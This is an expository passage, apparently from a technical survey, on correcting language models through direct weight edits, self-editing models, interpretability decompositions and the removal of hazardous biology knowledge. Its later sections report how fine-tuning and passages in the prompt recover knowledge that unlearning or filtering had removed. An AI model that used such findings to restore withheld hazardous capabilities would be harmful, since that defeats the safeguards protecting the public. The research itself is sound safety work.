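The quantity uᵀw_j is the part of a column that points along u. Setting α to 1 removes it, so the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Doing this to every column in the two layers raised accuracy on the practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Larger values of α reverse the push, and α = 3 raised accuracy to 48%. Using a random direction instead of u gave 12.5%. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to u on looping text, and raised accuracy to 55%. Each column has 1,024 entries, so Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

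| Test | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition-style problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others, since a model that never finishes can't give an answer. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra try to make Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, better at mathematics. Its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They concluded that the edit to Qwen removed an obstacle and didn't add mathematical ability.

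The attempt took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours that Astra spent waiting for a service to come back online. According to Barry, Astra settled on the edit after about 10 hours and used its last 17 runs of the model just to retest it. Astra may also have been somewhat lucky to find the edit. The team made only one attempt with each budget, and the attempt with 25 runs of the model reached just 14.1% on MATH-500.

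### Why the edit amounts to steering

A little algebra shows what the edit does. Let *a* be the list of activations that the matrix W receives, so that the MLP adds W*a* to the residual stream. Astra changed each chosen column by a multiple of the same vector u. If s is the list of those multiples, with a zero for every column left alone, the new matrix is

W′ = W − u sᵀ

and its output is

W′*a* = W*a* − u(sᵀ*a*) = W*a* − (sᵀ*a*) u

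The product sᵀ*a* is a single number, so the edited layer's output is its old output plus a multiple of u. This is steering, except that the size of the shift depends on the activations at each token, whereas ordinary steering shifts every token by the same amount.

For example, suppose W has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 3), and looping corresponds to the direction u = (1, 0). Editing only the first column with α = 6 gives s = (12, 0) and changes that column to (−10, 0).

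| Activations *a* | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Movement along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | (2, 3) | (−4, 3) | −6 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (−9, 3) | −12 |

The more active the first entry of *a* is, the more strongly the layer pushes away from looping. When that entry is inactive, the edit changes nothing, so it is more selective than a fixed steering vector would be.

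The same algebra applies to any edit of this rank-one form, including ROME's, so being equivalent to steering is not a defect in itself. It matters here because Astra found u by comparing activations on two sets of texts, the usual way to make a steering vector, rather than by finding the fault in the weights. It then stored the result in the weights.

ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, makes this case for a group at the University of California, San Diego. The group describes Astra as "acting like a clever researcher" who combined known steering techniques with made-up data. The group then improved the edit by keeping u and training s, which it calls a sensing vector. It also credits Astra for choosing to write short texts, which produced a substantially better direction than Qwen's own long answers.

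Barry showed that the rest of Astra's search was a standard mathematical problem. Finding u took Astra about 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and amounts took about 8 hours. The aim was a list s that pushes hard on looping tokens and barely affects productive ones. Barry wrote this as a linear program, which asks for the smallest total change that satisfies a set of inequalities:

minimise |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_n|

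subject to sᵀ*a* ≥ δ for looping tokens, and |sᵀ*a*| ≤ ε for productive tokens

Here δ is the smallest push wanted on looping tokens and ε is the largest allowed on productive ones. No s meets every condition, so the program adds a penalty for each violation. Solving it a couple of times, at about a minute each, produced an edit that changed an eighth as many weights. This edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in Barry's own tests. When Barry also replaced u with a direction calculated from the model's own answers, so that no language model worked out any part of the edit, the score was 47.8%.

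Goedecke would have tried the same approach as Astra and thinks any competent human researcher would have too. This is a fair reply to the claim that Astra has superhuman intuition about weights. It is a weaker objection to using language models for corrections, because few developers employ a researcher who can spend a day on each fault.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Maier's main complaint about the Qwen experiment was that it left out easier ways to stop the loops. Syed (2026) tried several in *A Bias in Disguise*. The simplest is to switch off the model's thinking mode, so it answers without a long chain of thought. The unedited model then scores 41.0% on MATH-500, which is most of the way to the edited model's 48.1%.

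Syed also fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, changing only the few weights with the largest gradients. This took 2 to 9 minutes on one chip, not counting the time to generate the answers. The table gives scores with thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Weights changed | How they were chosen | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15.4% |
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9% |
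| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | Largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |
| 131,072 | By Astra | 18.9% |

Improving a model by changing only 0.016% of its weights is little evidence that anybody had located the fault. Syed got a similar improvement by training about the same number of weights at random positions.

Astra's edit does badly in this table because it leaves the model thinking for a long time. When Syed tested the edits under the conditions of the original experiment, with up to 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and the fine-tuned ones about 46%. Adding the larger fine-tuned edit at half strength to Astra's gave the best result, 62.2%, with about half as many tokens as Astra's alone. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the fine-tuned one gets the model to stop when it has finished.

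The fine-tuned edit was also largely a form of steering. Most of the changes in the 1,398-weight edit were to columns whose activations hardly vary from token to token. If an activation is always close to μ, changing its column by Δ adds roughly μΔ to the residual stream at every token, which is a fixed steering vector. Syed confirmed this for a version that trained only four such columns. The original model scored 45.8% on 96 problems with three fixed vectors added, compared with 11.5% without them and 42.7% for the edited model.

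Goedecke compares Astra's edit to a language model patching a compiled program. Goedecke finds this impressive but argues that programmers still do better to write source code and compile it, and that developers, by analogy, do better to train the model. Syed's results partly support this. When answers had to be short, a few minutes of training beat the edit, which had taken about 10 hours of investigation. The edit was better for long answers, and it contributed something that this training had not.

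### A model that edits itself

Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had models from the same Qwen3.5 family edit themselves. Each session starts with a report on how the model fails at mathematics practice problems. At each turn, the model can run Python code that reads or changes its weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or read its own activations. It can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocks gradients and optimisers.

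To compare the edited and unedited weights, both versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let dᵢ be the change in the share of right answers to problem i. With m problems, the estimated improvement and its standard error are

δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

If the scores on four problems changed by +1, +0.5, 0 and −0.5, the average improvement would be 25 points with a standard error of 32, so it could easily be luck. With 490 problems that varied as much, the standard error would be about 3 points.

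Fan and colleagues used 490 problems that had not appeared in any session for their final evaluation, with eight answers to each. The model with 27 billion weights produced an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. An edit from another session raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Both gains are far too large to be luck, even allowing for the selection of the best results from eight sessions.

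In the other six sessions, the model submitted one more edit and withdrew five. Before each decision, the software tested the edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model could then choose to leave itself unchanged. This is a sensible safeguard that a developer could copy for any kind of correction.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But the gains did not build on each other, because every session began from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Three separate attempts would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

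In an earlier session, which gained 1.1 points, the model compared its activations on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. It then removed 5% of the difference from two matrices in layer 8. This is the same kind of edit as Astra's, and Fan and colleagues had supplied a function for it. The 6.6-point gain came from a cruder edit. The model added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every linear-attention layer, and fewer of its answers ran out of tokens. This is closer to trying different values for a setting and keeping the one that tests best than to reading the weights.

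The model read its weights when it repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal entries. The damaged copy solved nothing. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It first tested whether the damage was in the earliest layers and found that it wasn't. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median, and found a weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median. It capped all weights above 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others.

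The repair raised accuracy on new problems from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the matrix in layer 30 would have given 55.0%, so the model making the repair had found the fault but also changed undamaged parts. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of problems with images, which were not used in the session, from 7.3% to 70.2%. This was 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

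This is the clearest case of a language model finding a fault in a large network's weights. The model could find it because random noise on that scale stands out in a simple list of maximum values. A false belief or a tendency to flatter comes from ordinary training and doesn't necessarily make any weight unusually large, which may be why Astra could not find the sycophantic model.

Smaller models failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits, and most of its code didn't run. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their own weights. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The results on the repair task support this, but when the largest model edited its own weights under the same token limit as the others,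 it also withdrew its edit. Its successful sessions used a lower limit, which left time for more tests.

### Whether a built-in edit lasts

People often fine-tune a model after somebody has corrected it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested in August 2026 whether steering edits stored in the weights survive this. One of their edits made five models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, give briefer answers. They found a direction d for brevity and strengthened it in the matrices that write to the residual stream:

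W′ = W + c · d dᵀW

The number c sets the strength for each layer. Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights further, either on general instruction-and-answer examples or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that a model of human preferences scores highly. The table gives the average length of replies, in tokens, when the model was asked to answer briefly.

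| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned on examples | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average of all five | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The edit survived RLHF in every model. Fine-tuning on examples left it intact in three of the five, but undid most of it in Qwen3 and all of it in SOLAR. Another edit, which affected how often the models refuse requests, lost an average of 69% of its effect after fine-tuning on examples and 2% after RLHF. Only about one in a thousand of the fine-tuning examples opposed that edit, so later training can weaken a correction without targeting it.

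The edited weights themselves had hardly changed. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the edit the training had reversed:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The ratio is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if its effect on the strength of d in the weights is gone. It averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.008, even in models whose old behaviour had returned. Training had evidently restored the behaviour through other changes to the weights, much as a ROME edit can outweigh a fact that other layers still store. A developer who compared the weights before and after fine-tuning would therefore find the correction in place even when it no longer worked. Only testing the behaviour again can show whether the correction still works.

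## Recovering a readable program, or building one in

The source of Astra's Breakout network is the short program that Astra translated into weights. Networks trained in the ordinary way have no such program, and researchers have looked for a substitute in two ways. Some try to recover a readable program from the finished weights, much as a decompiler recovers code from a binary. Others change training so that parts of the network are readable from the start, or at least easy to remove.

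### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a group of features together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. MLPs make these connections hard to follow, because each one mixes thousands of neurons that seldom have a single meaning. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a stand-in for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder:

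a_ℓ = σ(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ is a long list of features, most of them zero. ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, computed from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Training sets the matrices E and D. Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a runnable replacement model.

For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% probability, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Agreement also depends on the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 600 million weights on the paper's own prompts.

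To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off. The output then matches the original exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it does so only because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder missed.

An attribution graph is a map of this corrected computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the first node's activation times the weight between the two nodes. In one example, the model was given the N and had to complete the acronym for the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed paths from each remaining word to a feature for its first letter, and from those features to one for saying "DAG".

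Two scores measure how much of the computation such a graph covers. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from tokens and features instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If each of three steps in a chain gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error term, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, so on average more than a third of the influence on the output began in error terms.

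The graphs capture some of how the original network works. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off a feature in that network, the effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. But the graphs have large gaps. Because attention is frozen, they show which information moved between tokens but not why. When asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to features for text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. When the model was asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why it refused. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones a developer most needs to understand.

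Nobody can edit an attribution graph and compile it back into a network, because the graph describes a single prompt and can't produce an output without the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by steering the model, changing its features while it ran.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced one version, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder:

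W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and most would mean nothing. The method looks for one in which each piece does a single job:

1. A helper network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token.
2. Training adjusts the pieces so that few are needed at a time and the remainder Δ stays small.
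3. Training also requires that removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, hardly changes the output. A search procedure looks for the most damaging combination.

The words "in any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed.

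Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and the model needed 205 of them for a typical token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces alone. The last column shows what share of its pretraining the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Share of pretraining |
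|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed pieces, with the others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| The needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The small gap in loss matters because late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computation. The pieces also failed the strictest test, which searched for harmful removals only among pieces that the helper network had marked as unneeded. After 20 steps of searching, the output changed moderately, and after 160 steps it no longer resembled the original network's output.

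Unlike an attribution graph, this description can be turned back into a network, simply by adding up the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues did so after editing one by hand. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its writing direction u with a direction u′ that favours the letter "o":

W′ = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ

The edited model tended to finish emoticons as surprised faces. The edit is rank-one, like ROME's, but the decomposition supplied the reading direction v, and nobody had to collect examples of the new behaviour. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but was no better on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both. The team says it picked this task because a few pieces seemed to deal only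 with emoticons, so most faults would be harder to edit this way.

The method doesn't yet work well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) proposed a variant that ties each piece to a feature in the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's. They tried both methods on one matrix from each of three models. To test legibility, they showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the Qwen3-8B matrix, it succeeded 57% of the time with the new pieces and 22% with those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would give 20%.

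Cao and colleagues then chose a feature and deleted from the weights the pieces that affected it most. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they deleted random pieces. For the older method the figure was 0.9, which is no better than chance. But the chosen feature still changed only about a twentieth as much as the other features did, so most of the effect was probably on other features. The tests also measured features rather than the model's answers, which a correction has to change.

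For very small networks, the recovered form can be a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and often gets a short, readable program. Other researchers have built compilers that turn RASP programs into transformer weights, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Combining the two might let a developer decompile a network, edit the program and compile it again. But the decompiled networks had learned tasks with exact rules, and nobody knows whether a short program could describe a network that has learned general English.

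### Training for readable parts

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are much less tangled than ordinary transformers because they leave out most connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which a person can follow.

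On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with one scores 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens the nested list scores only 0.05, and the circuit writes one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted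 from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Programmers find bugs in source code the same way, by reading it and noticing a case it handles wrongly.

Individual weights can be readable too. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

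These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, matching the model described in *Olmo 3*, which was trained for $2.75 million, would cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect. The sparse model makes it easier to choose what to change, but the change is still a form of steering.

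Concept bottleneck models get their readability from a list of named concepts. The network first predicts the concepts c from the input x, and then predicts the answer y from the concepts alone:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

If a concept bottleneck model gets a concept wrong, a person can overwrite it and rerun the step that computes the answer from the concepts. Early versions were small classifiers, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts. These models usually lose some accuracy because the bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the concepts don't cover, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Designers can let extra information bypass the bottleneck, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole answer.

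*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit that predicts a concept may also carry other information. Suppose a network that identifies birds has a unit for red wings, and training requires only that its value be above 0.5 when the wings are red. The network could use 0.6 for small red-winged birds and 0.9 for large ones. Somebody who corrects the value to 1 would then also make the network treat the bird as large. The paper proposes penalizing, during training, any information in a unit beyond its concept.

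### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

Some corrections don't require anyone to read the weights, only to know which ones to delete. Gradient routing, from *Gradient Routing* (2024), arranges this by controlling which weights each training example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called selective gradient masking. Before training starts, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for a subject that may have to go, such as biology. The label on each text then determines how training treats it:

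| Label on the text | Reserved weights when the model runs | Weights that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | In use | Reserved weights only |
| Not biology | Set to zero | All the others |
| Uncertain | In use | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. At any given loss on other subjects, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model's general ability was about that of an ordinary model with 5% less training. It needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to match an unfiltered model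 in that subject, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. A model that had been made to forget biology after training needed only 13 million.

Masking can beat filtering when some of the text to be removed is unlabelled. In another experiment, a small model learned from stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove its Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the weights reserved for Spanish were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the unlabelled text had no more lasting effect than ordinary training on less than 1% of it. The labelled Spanish had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. With filtering, the model learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses.

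The reserved weights are no easier to read than any others, and the developer has to choose the subject before training. Shilov and colleagues trained only small models, and they measured loss on text, not the ability to do anything dangerous. They also expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) relaxes the need to choose the subject before training for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs. It moves hazardous knowledge from an existing model into experts that the developer can then remove.

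### A model with program-written tables

In November 2026 Kim built a language model that has source code for part of its weights. A program designed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon counts patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text, such as which tokens tend to follow the previous one to five, and writes the results into tables that take up about 8 gigabytes. The tables then stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only a transformer with 103 million weights, which uses them at every token and learns how much to rely on them.

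The tables make up over 97% of what the model stores, but most of its ability evidently comes from the other 3%, which is unreadable. Kim compared models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perplexity was 46.4 with the tables and 52.1 for the same size of network trained without them.

Kim first tried to add new facts by writing them into the tables. This failed because the tables depend mostly on the last few tokens, which just before an answer are nearly always the same question template. The tokens "play for? Answer:" are the same whether the question is about Messi or somebody else. A separate edit layer therefore stores each fact as a record containing the subject's name, the network's activations at the point where the answer should begin, and the answer. The record takes effect only if the name appears word for word in the last 64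 tokens and the current activations closely match the stored ones (a cosine similarity of at least 0.93). The layer then raises each answer token's score above every other token's.

After 10,000 consecutive edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and 97.4% of their paraphrases, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged. Fine-tuning and LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of the edits and ruined the model's general predictions. Each record took about 12 milliseconds to store, and a person can read, replace or delete it.

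These are excellent results for direct questions, and many weight edits fail on paraphrases. But the rule for when a record applies also limits which questions it can affect. A record about Prince would not apply to a question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records", and a record giving Prince a new brother would not change the answer to a question about that brother's siblings. *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits a similar kind of memory table, tested questions that combine several facts and found that the model could use edited facts when it reasoned step by step, because the intermediate steps retrieved the right entries. A network with 103 million weights can do little such reasoning, so we can't tell from Kim's model whether the edit layer would work the same way in a capable assistant. It is also unclear whether a match of 0.93 would still separate the right questions from the wrong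 ones in long conversations. Further training would shift the activations, so the stored ones might stop matching, but storing all 10,000 records again would take only two minutes at 12 milliseconds each.

Another system from the same month is even closer to ordinary source code. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), a language model writes facts about science as plain sentences, along with a script that turns each sentence into one row of a table. Correcting a fact means editing its sentence and running the script again. The system beat every transformer whose weights the same language model had written, with about 1,800 times fewer parameters. But the test used multiple-choice science questions, and the system checks every stored fact for each question, so adding facts slows it down.

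### Whether an incomplete program can be source

A program's source compiles to the whole program, but most of the readable forms described here leave out part of the computation. This is a serious objection to calling them source. If a fault lies in the omitted part, editing the readable part won't fix it. Even a correct edit can cause errors if the omitted part depends on what the developer changed.

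Matching the original's outputs doesn't fully answer this objection. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a sham decomposition that has a separate piece for every training text, chosen to produce the right output for that text. It would reproduce the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore also requires that changing a replacement model have the same effect as changing the original. An edit is such a change, so this requirement matters more for correction than matching outputs does.

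Short descriptions of a network's computation tend to fail when the pieces they leave out can interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough to predict a closing bracket in a line of mathematics, but the prediction failed completely once their search could partly restore the other pieces. For a slightly shorter version of the same line, a description that allowed for this interference needed 162 pieces.

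A reasonable reply is that people also repair ordinary programs they only partly understand. SektionEins fixed Apple's signature check without having the source of the whole program, and the fix worked because everything it didn't touch stayed in place. The emoticon edit has the same advantage, because the remainder and the other pieces are still in the weights. Running a replacement model instead of the original would discard the unread part. Bushnaq and colleagues argue similarly that a decomposition only has to hold up under the changes people want to make. The GPL's test is compatible with this, since it defines source code as the form people prefer to edit. So far people have little reason to prefer these forms for a large model, because fine-tuning on 947 examples beat the hand edit even on a task chosen to suit the hand edit.

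How much an omission matters depends on the correction. A developer who wants different emoticons can edit one piece and test the result. Removing hazardous knowledge is harder, because another copy may be in the part nobody has read. For this task, the reserved weights of Shilov and colleagues are more useful, even though nobody can read them.

Some faults also occur because a feature that should have been active was not. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when a name is familiar. If those other features switch them off by mistake, the model invents an answer. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so the graph of an invented answer would omit the features that should have prevented it. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about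 a made-up person, Michael Batkin, so they already had to suspect what was missing.

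## Two faults corrected at every level

A method that works on one fault may fail on another, so the fairest way to compare the levels is to correct the same fault at each. Researchers have come close to doing this for hazardous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, and for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the data

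In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

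The two-stage version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computation of a training run. It took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at the $2 per chip-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. The filter depended on labelled examples that other researchers had already paid for. Correcting a finished model this way would still take another pretraining run.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). These questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the most sensitive parts. Many are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare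 them. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues are modest about this result, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training text on a dangerous subject would be harder to get than computing time.

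But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool might therefore find what its training left out. Circuit breaking, which trains small added weights to scramble the activations that hazardous text produces, did make models worse at using such passages. But fine-tuning, even on harmless text, soon removed its effect on stored knowledge. Filtering and circuit breaking together worked in more cases than either alone, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

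### Unlearning it afterwards

Li and colleagues had tried to remove the same kind of knowledge from finished models. They introduced an early version of representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to minimise

‖h′(x_f) − (h(x_f) + c·u)‖² + α‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here h and h′ are the activations at one layer of the original model and of the model being trained. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text, x_f, a distance c along a direction u. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text, x_r, where they were, and α sets its weight. In the early version, u was the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in the subject. RMU uses a random direction instead.

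The results looked excellent. For a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the target subjects but mostly harmless. When Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge, linear probes on the activations scored barely above chance, and a long automated search for a prompt that would recover an answer produced only gibberish. They concluded that the method did more than hide the information superficially.

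Neither of those checks changed the model's weights. Later work changed them and found that a little further training restores much of what such methods remove. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in, Rathi and Radford found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that filtering training data was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

A small example shows how knowledge can pass every test of a model's answers and still be there. Suppose a network stores a hundred facts in the weights w₁ to w₁₀₀, and all of them reach the output through one shared weight, g. Its answer about fact i is g·wᵢ, and the right answer is always 1. A training step on fact i changes the two weights involved by

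Δg = η(1 − g·wᵢ)·wᵢ

Δwᵢ = η(1 − g·wᵢ)·g

Unlearning can set g to zero, which makes every answer zero. Filtering leaves g at 1 and the stored facts at zero, so the two networks give identical answers. Suppose someone then trains each network on a single fact, in small steps, until that answer is right.

| Network | g at the start | Stored facts at the start | The other 99 answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
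| Unlearned | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Filtered | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the unlearned network, one lesson brings most of the other facts back. The filtered network has to learn each of them separately.

Real networks are much more tangled than this, but RMU does leave a lot in place. Li and colleagues found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough, so whatever the other layers held about the subject stayed there.

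### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this explanation with languages. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model is what perfectly unlearning Korean should produce. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities on text in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model.

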